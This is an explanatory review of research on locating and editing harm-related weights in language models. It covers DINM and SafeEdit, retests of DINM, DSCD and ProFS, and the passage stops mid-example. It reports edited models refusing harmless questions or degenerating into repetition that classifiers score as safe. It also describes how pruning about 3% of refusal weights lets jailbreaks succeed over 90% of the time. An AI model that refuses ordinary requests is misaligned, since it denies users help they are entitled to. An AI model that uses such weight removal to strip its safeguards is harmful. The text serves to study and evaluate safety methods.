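# Localising harmful behaviour in language model parameters by contrasting safe and unsafe responses

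## What is compared, and what counts as a region of parameters

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Localising harmful behaviour means searching for the weights that produce harmful output. Researchers usually pair a harmful request with a safe response (a refusal or a harmless answer) and an unsafe response (an answer that supplies the harmful content), then look for where the model processes the two responses differently. Depending on the method, they then retrain the selected weights, set them to zero, or freeze them so that later training cannot change them.

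In most safety work, developers train a model on good answers until it declines bad requests. This works for plain requests, but jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it has learned to refuse, can get round it. Harmful fine-tuning, which is later training that weakens a model's safety, whether intentionally or not, can undo it. If a small part of the network produces the harmful answers, removing that part might last longer than teaching the model to decline. This depends on such a part existing, and on the contrast between safe and unsafe responses identifying that part rather than something merely correlated with it.

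### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token by a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The hidden state is this vector as it stands after a given layer. Each layer adds to it twice: an attention block brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's vector alone. Leaving out some rescaling steps, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) does, the rule is

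new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Both blocks only add to the hidden state, so it is a running sum of everything written to it so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that it is also the only channel between the blocks. This helps researchers looking for a behaviour, because anything one layer passes to the next must appear in the hidden state, which they can read after every layer.

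The feed-forward block needs a closer look, because many methods edit it. It has two matrices. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described the rows of the first as keys and the rows of the second as values. The block multiplies the incoming vector by each key and passes the result through a simple function, which gives one coefficient m per key. It then uses the coefficients to weigh the value vectors v:

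output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

This description is matrix multiplication written out row by row, so it is true of any such block. Geva and colleagues found that the rows are often interpretable. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, asked people to study the texts that activated each key most, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the paper's example, one key is activated by text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its paired value favours "while" as the next word. Newer models compute the coefficients with an extra matrix, but the last step is the same weighted sum, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description.

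The second matrix is the value matrix of the feed-forward block, which is also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Researchers choose to edit it because it writes the block's output into the hidden state, and because its contents stay the same from prompt to prompt while the coefficients change. But a layer's prediction depends on how its value vectors are combined as well as on what each one contains. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its individual values' top predictions. The sign of a coefficient also matters, and it can be negative in newer models. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) found value vectors that favour offensive words under a positive coefficient and harmless ones under a negative coefficient.

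The smallest region could be a single weight, which is one entry in one matrix. A larger region could be a neuron or a layer. A neuron is a whole row or column of a matrix, though in the feed-forward block the word usually means one coefficient together with its key and its value. A layer is one attention block plus one feed-forward block. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a value vector has 1,024 weights, a value matrix has about 4.2 million, and the 16 layers together have 65,536 feed-forward neurons.

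A direction, by contrast, is a vector in the space of hidden states, such as the one from the average safe response to the average unsafe one. It doesn't belong to any particular weight, but it can still be removed from a matrix. If d is a direction of length 1, replacing each value vector v with v − (v·d)d prevents the block from writing anything along d, but slightly changes almost every weight in the matrix.

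The literature does not use terms for parameter regions consistently. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, use "neuron" for a single weight, while Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, compare four lines of work that each choose a different unit. "Localised region" can cover any set of layers, neurons, directions or weights that a method selects, but the term does not imply that the region can produce the behaviour on its own. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that deleting their selected weights weakens the behaviour. The region is necessary but far from sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights does not work at all.

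### One prompt, two responses, three contrasts

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" A safe response declines and explains that selling stolen property is a crime, while an unsafe response names likely buyers and explains how to approach them.

Ideally the two responses form a contrast pair, meaning two texts that differ mainly in harmfulness. These two do not match very well, because one opens with an apology and the other with information, and they probably differ in length and tone too. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes accidental differences in wording, but not the apology if every safe response begins with one. This weakness affects all three ways of making the contrast.

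Comparing hidden states takes the least computation and requires no training. One runs the model over each response, records the vectors at every layer and subtracts. Wang and colleagues do this with a single pair and measure the distance between the two vectors at each layer; their method, DINM, edits the layer where the distance is greatest. With many examples, one can instead average the hidden states over the tokens of each response, average again over each group, and subtract one group's mean from the other's. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) obtains its directions this way. The comparison shows where the hidden states differ, but the difference may arise elsewhere. Hidden states are running sums, so a large gap at a late layer can have built up over earlier layers.

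A second approach uses gradients, and for that one needs a loss, a number that training tries to make small. For a response to a prompt it is the negative log-probability:

L = −log p(response | prompt)

A model assigns a response its probability token by token. If a three-token response gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 0.0625 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 2.77. A less probable response has a higher loss. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as one nudges the weight w, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for every weight at once. Multiplying the two gives an importance score, an estimate of how much a behaviour depends on that weight:

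I = w × ∂L/∂w

Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. Suppose w is 0.2 and the gradient of the loss on the unsafe response is −0.5. Then I is −0.1, so deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the unsafe response about 10% less probable. Wei and colleagues use only the absolute value of I. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign because it distinguishes weights that make the response more probable from those that make it less probable. Their method, B-TAP, prunes only the first group.

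The score identifies weights that support answering the thief if it is computed on the unsafe response, and weights that support turning him away if it is computed on the safe one. It is a linear approximation of the effect of deleting a single weight, so it may not predict the effect of deleting thousands together, and the experimenter has to test that by deleting them. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, object to the loss because the probability of one fixed text measures safety only indirectly. They instead take the gradient of a judge model's safety rating of the model's own responses.

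The remaining option is to train one copy of the model on unsafe responses and another on safe responses, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. This cancels the starting weights and any change common to both copies, such as learning the format of the examples. Contrastive weight steering subtracts the resulting vector from the original model's weights. This approach requires two training runs. It gives a difference for every weight that was trained, so singling out a small region requires an additional selection rule.

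### Why methods add a benign reference set

An unsafe response is also fluent text, so the weights that matter most for producing it include those used for grammar, staying on topic and ordering steps. Deleting all the weights that matter most would stop harmless answers as well as harmful ones.

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small add-on module on false or toxic answers and subtracted it from a module trained on ordinary ones. As they subtracted more, truthfulness fell and the text became repetitive, because the first module had also learned to compose coherent answers. They got better results by subtracting only the component that the two modules did not share. Refusals raise the same difficulty, because only some of what a model does to produce one concerns safety. Wei and colleagues point out that to decline a request for the steps of a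 fraud, a model must first understand that someone wants a list of steps, then recognise that fraud is illegal, then phrase a polite refusal.

Their remedy has become common. One computes importance scores twice, once on the behaviour of interest and once on a reference set of ordinary instructions and answers, and selects the weights that rank high in the first scoring but not in the second. Orgad and colleagues do this with unsafe responses as the first set. Wang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the editing step that keeps the edited model's answer to an ordinary question close to the original model's. A reference set can protect only the abilities that its examples exercise. Li and colleagues still found a sizeable overlap between safety and utility weights in 2026, so the problem is not limited to older models.

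### Toxicity, compliance and refusal

"Harmful" covers at least two behaviours here. One is toxicity, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) defined for its labellers as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the start of a sentence and using a classifier to score the completion for offensive language. Duan and colleagues, for example, score the first ten tokens that follow each of 1,199 provocative openings. The other is compliance with harmful requests, meaning that the model supplies what the person asked for.

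Toxic language and dangerous help can easily occur separately. A polite guide to selling a stolen painting contains no toxic words, and a string of insults doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so evidence that a method removes swearing doesn't show that it removes dangerous help. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests for the EU's AI law, lists the two separately but scores both with the same toxicity detector, which probably wouldn't flag the polite guide. Titles don't reliably show which of the two a paper studies either. Wang and colleagues call their work "detoxifying" but test harmful requests.

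Studies of compliance must also distinguish two kinds of weights, because confusing them reverses the meaning of a result. Removing harmful-generation weights makes a model less able to write harmful answers, while removing refusal weights makes it less safe because they help it decline harmful requests. The term "safety regions" generally refers to refusal weights. Wei and colleagues deleted about 3% of the weights in two Llama 2 chat models, selected by their importance for refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from zero to over 90%, while performance on ordinary tasks (utility) changed little. Orgad and colleagues later tested both kinds of weights and found that the two sets hardly overlapped. Pruning either set left the behaviour supported by the other largely intact.

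Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, extracted one direction for the harmfulness of an instruction and another for refusal. Pushing the hidden states of a harmless instruction along either direction made models refuse it. When the models were asked whether the instruction could cause harm, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed their answer to yes, but pushing along the refusal direction generally did not. So if a method finds a large difference between an apology and a guide to stealing art, it may have found harmful content, a judgement about the request, or only a tendency to apologise.

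### Training-based defences, and what the tests measure

The main rivals to localisation are two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers, which for safety means lowering the loss of the safe response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, uses both responses. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen reference copy of the model, which discourages the new model from drifting far, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. With y⁺ for the safe response, y⁻ for the unsafe one, p₀ for the reference model's probabilities and β for a constant that sets how tightly the reference binds, the loss is

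L = −log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] )

where σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DPO thus feeds on the same pairs as the localisation methods. The difference is that neither SFT nor DPO chooses a region beforehand; whichever weights reduce the loss will move. LoRA is a cheaper way to run either of them. It freezes each full matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, whose product it adds, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. The LoRA modules of Hu and colleagues amounted to 0.124% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. One can also combine the two approaches, by localising first and then applying SFT or DPO to the selected weights alone.

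Experimenters measure harmfulness by sending the model harmful requests, often with jailbreaks, and reporting how many succeed. The result depends heavily on how success is judged. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response lacked typical refusal phrases, so gibberish counted as harmful. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that agrees with human labels about 97% of the time. Orgad and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1 and gives little credit to an answer without specific, relevant information. This suits pruning experiments, where a damaged model may neither refuse nor say anything useful.

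Safety scores mean little by themselves, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect one. Studies therefore also measure utility, fluency and over-refusal. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills measure utility. Fluency measures, often based on how much a text repeats itself, detect rambling output. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own prompts because a model can do well on a mathematics test and still refuse a novelist's harmless request about a stolen painting.

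## Editing the layer where safe and unsafe answers differ most (DINM)

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) is named after the monitoring of nerves during surgery. It comes from knowledge editing, a group of methods that change one thing a model has learned, usually a fact, without retraining the whole model. Fact editors typically find where to edit by following the subject of a sentence, such as a city's name, through the network. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this does not suit harmful requests, because a long jailbreak prompt often has no clear subject and the harm lies in the meaning of the whole answer. DINM therefore finds the layer to edit by comparing whole safe and unsafe answers.

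### One example, one matrix, ten steps

DINM needs a single example, made up of a harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt (x), a safe response (y⁺) and an unsafe response (y⁻). DINM chooses its layer by the Euclidean (ordinary straight-line) distance between the hidden states of the two responses:

selected layer = the ℓ that maximises ‖hℓ(y⁺) − hℓ(y⁻)‖

The localised region is the MLP value matrix of that layer, which in a 7-billion-parameter model holds less than 1% of the weights. DINM freezes everything else and trains this matrix for ten steps. The loss has one term for the edit and one for keeping the model otherwise unchanged:

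L_edit = −log p(y⁺ | x, s)

L_keep = KL( p_edited(· | q, s) ‖ p_original(· | q, s) )

L = 0.1 × L_edit + L_keep

Here q is an ordinary question, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. DINM adds a fixed suffix, s, to every prompt, both during and after the edit. The suffix begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer", followed by a request for the right response.

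DINM uses the unsafe response to help choose the layer, but not in the loss. After that, the method amounts to SFT on one refusal, with updates confined to one matrix. This training makes the refusal more probable without directly targeting harmful content, so it could weaken the harmful answer or simply teach the model to apologise.

### SafeEdit and the main results

Wang and colleagues also built SafeEdit, the benchmark that most later work on this kind of editing uses. They had GPT-4 write 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories (offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activities, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics). They combined these with 48 jailbreak prompts they had collected, and split both questions and jailbreaks into separate training, validation and test sets. The test set pairs each of ten questions per category with 15 jailbreaks, for a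 total of 1,350 items.

GPT-4 also wrote the safe responses, and was instructed to open with a set apology and then explain the refusal. Most of the unsafe responses came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The distance between hidden states therefore reflects which model wrote each text, as well as the apology.

For each test item, the experimenters edit the model on that item, test it immediately, and restore the original model before the next item. Defence success is the share of items where the edited model safely answers the prompt it was just edited on. This is an easy test, so defence generalisation, which averages results on four variants, is more informative. After an edit on the stolen-art question, for instance, the experimenters test the model on the question without a jailbreak, the same question under another jailbreak, a question about manipulating stocks under the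 original jailbreak, and a new question under a new jailbreak.

DINM raised defence generalisation from 43.51% to 86.74% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model without such training. The best of the other editing methods reached 74.04% on LLaMA2 and 66.12% on Mistral. After an edit on a question from one category, more than 70% of responses in the other eight categories were safe on LLaMA2, and about 95% or more on Mistral. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts of every category activate the same region. But a general tendency to refuse would produce the same pattern, and some of their other observations fit that explanation better. For example, the edited models usually apologised and declined to answer when asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court.

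### Against SFT and DPO

SFT and DPO learn once from a whole training set, whereas DINM learns from one item at a time, so Wang and colleagues made an additional test set, SafeEdit_test_ALL, that shares no text with what any of the methods had learned from. They ran DINM on it three times, each time with a different single example. The safety figures below are averages of two tests, the bare harmful question and the new question under a new jailbreak. The question-answering figures are scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

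| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: safe responses (%) | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: question answering | Mistral-7B: safe responses (%) | Mistral-7B: question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.93 | 55.15 | 47.96 | 51.24 |
| SFT | 81.30 | 54.63 | 87.53 | 10.25 |
| DPO | 84.20 | 50.14 | 93.70 | 6.12 |
| DINM | 92.20 | 51.62 | 97.12 | 42.88 |

This is impressive for a method that uses one example and ten steps, but its lead on LLaMA2 is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's appendix lists the three runs as 84.32%, 87.53% and 92.84%. These average 88.23%, rather than the reported 92.20%, and the weakest run is level with DPO. The choice of example evidently matters a good deal.

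The collapse of Mistral's question answering under SFT and DPO is the most striking result in the table, and it probably has as much to do with the training data as with the lack of a localised region. According to Wang and colleagues, both methods trained only on harmful prompts, with refusals as the desired answers, whereas DINM also used a KL penalty and an ordinary question to limit unwanted changes. A developer using SFT in practice would include ordinary questions with ordinary answers, but that comparison is missing. The damage also did not extend to every task, since Mistral's summarisation scores were above the unedited model's after both SFT and DPO, and slightly below them after DINM. Wang and colleagues attribute DINM's advantage to reduced toxicity in the edited matrix, which they measured with a probe, but safety scores like these cannot show whether that is the reason.

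### What the location, the tuning and the suffix each contribute

DINM combines a choice of layer, a short training run and a sentence added to the prompt. Wang and colleagues removed these one at a time. The table gives the percentage of safe responses across all five tests (defence success and the four variants) and on the hardest variant alone, which pairs a new question with a new jailbreak. The five-test averages for the unedited models are calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues list for each test.

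| | Mistral-7B: all tests | Mistral-7B: hardest test | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: all tests | LLaMA2-7B-Chat: hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.10 | 48.70 | 43.70 | 21.15 |
| Suffix only | 71.64 | 74.81 | 64.75 | 55.33 |
| Edit without suffix | 80.33 | 60.60 | 81.74 | 52.17 |
| Edit and suffix, random layer | 67.88 | 62.07 | 80.26 | 60.07 |
| Edit and suffix, no KL penalty | 97.40 | 93.37 | 89.96 | 76.67 |
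| Full DINM | 96.55 | 93.59 | 88.59 | 77.54 |

Adding the suffix, a sentence in the prompt, without changing any weights gets about half of DINM's total gain on each model. On the hardest test, the suffix alone does better than the edit, with 74.81% against 60.60% on Mistral. Without the suffix, the edited Mistral handles the prompt it has learned from almost perfectly (99.06%), but little of this carries over to new questions under new jailbreaks. The wide generalisation from a single example therefore depends on the suffix. A blunter suffix, which told the model to refuse unsafe requests, raised Mistral's average further, to 98.74%, but cut its average general performance by 11.17%.

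The KL penalty, by contrast, has little effect. Removing it raised the safety averages by about a point and changed question-answering scores by less than 1.5 points, down on Mistral and up on LLaMA2. The penalty's reference set is a single ordinary question, and it does not seem to do much to protect the model's ordinary behaviour.

Wang and colleagues emphasise the choice of layer most. Editing a random layer instead of the selected one cut Mistral's average from 96.55% to 67.88%, and LLaMA2's from 88.59% to 80.26%. Mistral's result was worse than the 71.64% it reached with the suffix alone and no training. However, the random layer was layer 1 of 32, an extreme choice. In the paper's appendix, editing layers 15 and 31 of Mistral gave averages of 76.73% and 77.57%, still 19 to 20 points below the selected layer.

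That is still a substantial loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the edit comes closer to the true toxic layer, which on Mistral was layer 32. Yet moving the edit from layer 15 to layer 31 gains less than one point, while moving it from layer 31 to layer 32 gains 19. It would be surprising if stored harmfulness were so sharply concentrated in one layer. Layer 32 is special because it makes the last addition to the hidden state before the model turns that state into a next word. A few training steps there can push the opening words of an apology almost directly into the output, whether or not that layer stores harmful knowledge.

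### Does the distance favour late layers?

On Mistral, DINM selected layer 32, the last one, for all 1,350 test items. On LLaMA2, which also has 32 layers, it selected layer 29 for 1,147 items, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. Because every selected layer is among the last four, the selection may reflect a layer's depth rather than its role in harmful behaviour.

There is a geometric reason to suspect this. Two vectors of length r at an angle θ are 2r·sin(θ/2) apart, so the distance grows with their length even if the angle stays the same. Two hidden states of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees are 1 apart, while two of length 10 at an angle of 20 degrees are about 3.5 apart. DINM would select the layer that produced the second pair, although the safe and unsafe hidden states point in more similar directions there.

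Hidden states get longer with depth. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proved that in the now standard design, where each block rescales its input before using it, the expected squared length after layer l lies between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. Here d is the number of entries in the vector. At layer 32, the length is therefore roughly four to seven times √d. The growth can be much steeper in trained models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes it as often reaching several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers.

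The extra length may not make much difference to what the model computes. Each block rescales its input, so the direction of a hidden state matters far more than its size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a single entry can become very large without much altering what the next block computes. Two hidden states can therefore be far apart in raw distance but differ little in their effect on the model. Wang and colleagues used the raw distance. Dividing each distance by the length of the vectors, or comparing angles, would be an easy check. Until someone runs that check on their data, the selected layer is weak evidence about where harmful behaviour originates.

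Work with other measures points to earlier layers. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simple linear classifier on the hidden states of each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On all three of their models, it did best at layers 10 to 15 and slightly worse in earlier and later layers. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) used SafeEdit to test methods that add a vector to the hidden state while the model is running. It got good results at layers 24 and 25, which it describes as intermediate. These results make it hard to speak of one toxic layer, but they don't contradict DINM outright, because recognising a harmful request differs from writing the answer, and adding a vector differs from retraining a matrix. Training a refusal into Mistral's last layer may be effective even if the harmful answer comes from elsewhere in the model.

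### Repetition that passes for safety

Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that DINM struggles to produce fluent text and often repeats sentences. Their printed examples show this. After the edit on the stolen-art prompt, Mistral answers that prompt by giving the same warning about the law three times, and the paper marks the answer as safe. Their fluency score, which is lower for repetitive text, fell from 5.34 to 4.58 on Mistral and from 6.66 to 5.28 on LLaMA2.

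The 2025 tests by Lu and colleagues showed that DINM can earn a good safety score while badly damaging a model's answers to harmless requests. They added a measure of how closely the edited model's answers to these requests resemble the original model's, on a scale up to 100. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which is newer than the models DINM was first tested on, defence generalisation reached 99.40%, but similarity was only 3.92 and fluency on harmless requests dropped from 7.89 to 1.20. When a user asked what to eat while ill, the edited model apologised repeatedly. Its TriviaQA score fell by less than two points, so a standard knowledge test alone would have shown almost none of the damage. The damage varied between models, with similarity at 13.55 on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and 66.16 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

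Their remedy, ToxEdit, trains a copy of the value matrix and keeps the original. The linear classifier sends a prompt through the edited copy only if it classifies the prompt as harmful. On LLaMA3 this gave 98.55% defence generalisation with a similarity of 95.36. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier, so that every prompt went through the edited copy, safety barely changed and similarity fell to 6.71. So the edited copy had learned to refuse nearly everything, and it was the classifier that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. ToxEdit edits a different layer from DINM and trains without a KL penalty, but it uses the same kind of single refusal as its training example.

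Dong, Tang and colleagues published the most thorough retest, *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, in February 2026. They focused on DINM because they knew of no other editing method that chose its location by looking for toxicity. They ran it on six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama2, Llama3, Mistral, Ministral, Qwen2 and Qwen3. They also wrote a detector for severe repetition, which flags a response if one token dominates it, repeated phrases make up most of it, or it ends in a loop. They made the detector deliberately conservative to avoid flagging ordinary redundancy.

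On 50 SafeEdit items, DINM removed nearly all unsafe responses. But on Llama3, Mistral and Ministral, the new responses were almost entirely repetition, like the paper's example "Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels such an answer as safe because it contains nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification, in which the model loses the ability to answer instead of learning to decline requests. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition.

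This first experiment is somewhat unfair to DINM on Mistral. It used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for all six models. Wang and colleagues had used that rate for LLaMA2, but a rate 50 times smaller, 10⁻⁵, for Mistral. Dong and colleagues also tested five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, with up to 15 steps. On Mistral, high rates eliminated unsafe responses but produced highly repetitive text. Low rates reduced unsafe responses gradually, with some increase in repetition, but the reduction levelled off before reaching what Dong and colleagues considered meaningful detoxification. This is hard to reconcile with the 95% defence success that Wang and colleagues reported at 10⁻⁵. Different judges may explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues used a small trained classifier in 2024 and Dong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2026.

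For their remaining experiments, Dong and colleagues counted both repetition and unsafe responses as failures and chose the settings that produced the fewest failures for each model. The best learning rate differed tenfold between models. The chosen settings did not always work as well on a different sample of prompts.

#### Ten edits in a row

SafeEdit's procedure restores the original model after each item, so it does not test what happens when a developer fixes one problem after another. Dong and colleagues edited each model on ten harmful prompts in sequence, without restoring it, and tested all ten prompts after every edit. If the edits were removing harmful content from a shared region, failures should fall with each edit, but they did so only on Llama2. Llama3, Mistral and Qwen3 became heavily repetitive. On Ministral, the edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased.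 Qwen2 did well at first but got worse after the eighth edit. Ten prompts in one random order is a small experiment, but a deployed model would need many more than ten corrections. Wang and colleagues had already listed repeated editing as future work.

#### Nine languages

Dong and colleagues also tested DINM in nine languages, using 100 items (60 from SafeEdit and 40 from another safety benchmark) translated from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. When they edited and tested in the same language, only Qwen2-7B improved consistently across all nine. DINM's effect on the other models weakened considerably, especially in Bengali and Hindi. When they edited in English and tested in the other languages, most models kept little of the benefit, and Qwen2 was again the main exception.

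If DINM had removed the model's ability to explain how to sell a stolen painting, we would expect its explanations to get worse in French as well as in English. Weak transfer to other languages suggests that the edit mostly teaches the model to refuse in English. This is not conclusive, because a model might store harmful knowledge separately for each language. In that case, the single matrix that DINM edits would cover only part of the behaviour.

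DINM can work well, as it did on Qwen2-7B. On the 100 English items, the model's unsafe responses fell from 84 to 7 by the classifier's count and from 88 to 3 by the human annotators' count. After the same edit, which was made in English, 3 of its Chinese responses were unsafe according to the classifier and 2 according to the annotators. Nobody has explained why DINM works so much better on this model than on the others, including its successor Qwen3. Until someone does, the only way to find out whether it will work on a new model is to try it.

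### DSCD: acting on the next word instead of the weights

An earlier method with the same first author, DSCD (Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding), tries to get some of DINM's benefit without editing the model's parameters. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that DINM picks one layer for an entire response, although the relevant layer may change from token to token. DSCD compares layers for each token and adjusts the next-token probabilities as the model writes.

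It relies on a technique called early exit. Normally only the final layer's hidden state goes to the output step that assigns a probability to each possible next token. One can send an intermediate hidden state there instead and obtain the prediction the model would have made had it stopped at that layer. DSCD uses the predictions of four layers:

- the final layer, with prediction q_E
- a toxic layer, with prediction q_T, which DSCD finds by DINM's distance between a safe and an unsafe response
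- a safety layer, with prediction q_S, which is the layer whose prediction differs most from q_T
- a hallucination layer, with prediction q_H, which is the layer whose prediction differs most from q_E

The toxic layer stays the same throughout a response, so the token-by-token choice concerns only the safety and hallucination layers. DSCD combines the predictions into an estimate of what the model should avoid, and divides the final layer's prediction by it:

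q_avoid = q_H − q_S + q_T

new probability ∝ q_E / q_avoid

Suppose the final layer gives "First" a probability of 0.5 and "Sorry" 0.3, while the toxic layer gives them 0.6 and 0.1. If the other two layers give both words 0.1, their contributions cancel, and q_avoid is 0.6 for "First" and 0.1 for "Sorry". Dividing the final layer's probabilities by q_avoid gives about 0.83 for "First" and 3 for "Sorry", so if these are the only candidates, "Sorry" ends up with a probability of 78%. To keep the text sensible, DSCD considers only tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the highest.

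The full version of DSCD needs a safe and an unsafe response to every prompt to find the toxic layer, which is awkward for a system that has to answer new prompts. A faster version fixes the toxic layer in advance, at layer 28 for LLaMA2, layer 31 for Mistral and layer 27 of 28 for Qwen2. All three are late layers again, but this does not independently support DINM's choice, because DSCD uses the same raw distance as DINM.

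Used alone, the full version of DSCD raised the share of safe responses on SafeEdit from 57.52% to 65.93% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, from 43.26% to 51.26% on Mistral and from 42.07% to 57.93% on Qwen2. These gains are modest next to DINM's. DSCD is more useful as an addition to other defences, because it doesn't change the weights and can run on any model whose hidden states are accessible. On Qwen2, adding the faster version raised the share of safe responses from 56.40% to 74.00% for a model trained with SFT, and from 50.79% to 58.40% for one trained with DPO. Anyone with the weights can run the model without DSCD, so it offers no protection against misuse of an openly released model.

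Adding DSCD to DINM gave a small benefit, which varied with the method used to judge responses. Dong, Zhang and colleagues reran DINM for this comparison and got an average of 74.84% on Mistral, far below the 96.55% that Wang and colleagues had reported for the same five tests. Adding the full version of DSCD raised it to 78.47%. On LLaMA2, DINM scored 95.20% and the combination 98.81% when a small trained classifier judged the responses, but 61.33% and 63.67% when GPT-4o did. Dong, Zhang and colleagues trust GPT-4o more because, they argue, the classifier reacts to familiar words rather than the meaning of the response.

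They also tested each layer separately on LLaMA2. Avoiding only the toxic layer raised the share of safe responses from 57.52% to 61.71%. Avoiding only the hallucination layer, which DSCD finds without using any safe or unsafe responses, raised it to 60.00%.

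## Projecting a toxic subspace out of the weights (ProFS and GLOSS)

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) edits the same kind of matrix as the one DINM trains to produce a refusal, but it requires no training. It uses a few hundred pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences to find the directions in the hidden state that separate them, then deletes those directions from the MLP value matrices in roughly the upper half of the network. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS to reduce toxic language, so most of the paper's tests measure insults and swearing rather than compliance with harmful requests.

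A subspace is everything one can reach by scaling and adding a given set of directions. Two directions span a plane, for example. ProFS is based on the idea that toxicity occupies a subspace of only a few dimensions within a hidden state that has a thousand or more.

### How ProFS finds the directions and removes them

The sentence pairs come from an existing dataset, and both sentences in each pair begin with the same few words. One continues harmlessly, and the other comes from a text generator that steers towards toxic language. ProFS runs both through the model and records one vector per sentence at each layer.

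Uppaal and colleagues assume that each vector is a sum of several parts. For the toxic sentence x⁺ and the non-toxic sentence x⁻ of a pair,

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻

Here μ is the average vector of the non-toxic sentences, which mostly reflects frequent words such as "the" and "and", and a⁺ and a⁻ are numbers that set how much of it each sentence contains. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f gives the amount of each. C and g do the same for context, meaning what the sentences are about, and u is noise. Because both sentences of a pair have the same context, that part cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other:

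x⁺ − x⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + (u⁺ − u⁻)

The frequent-word part survives if the two sentences contain different amounts of it, so ProFS has to remove it separately. At each layer it takes these steps:

1. Subtract the vectors of each pair and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T.
2. Remove from every row its component along μ.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to T. This finds the direction v₁ along which the rows have the greatest total squared length, then the direction v₂ that does so at right angles to v₁, and so on. Keep the top k directions.
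4. Form P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ and replace the value matrix W with (I − P)W.

Multiplying by I − P removes whatever part of a vector lies in the subspace. Take a hidden state with only two dimensions, one toxic direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and a value vector w = (2, 1). The component of w along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so

(I − P)w = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

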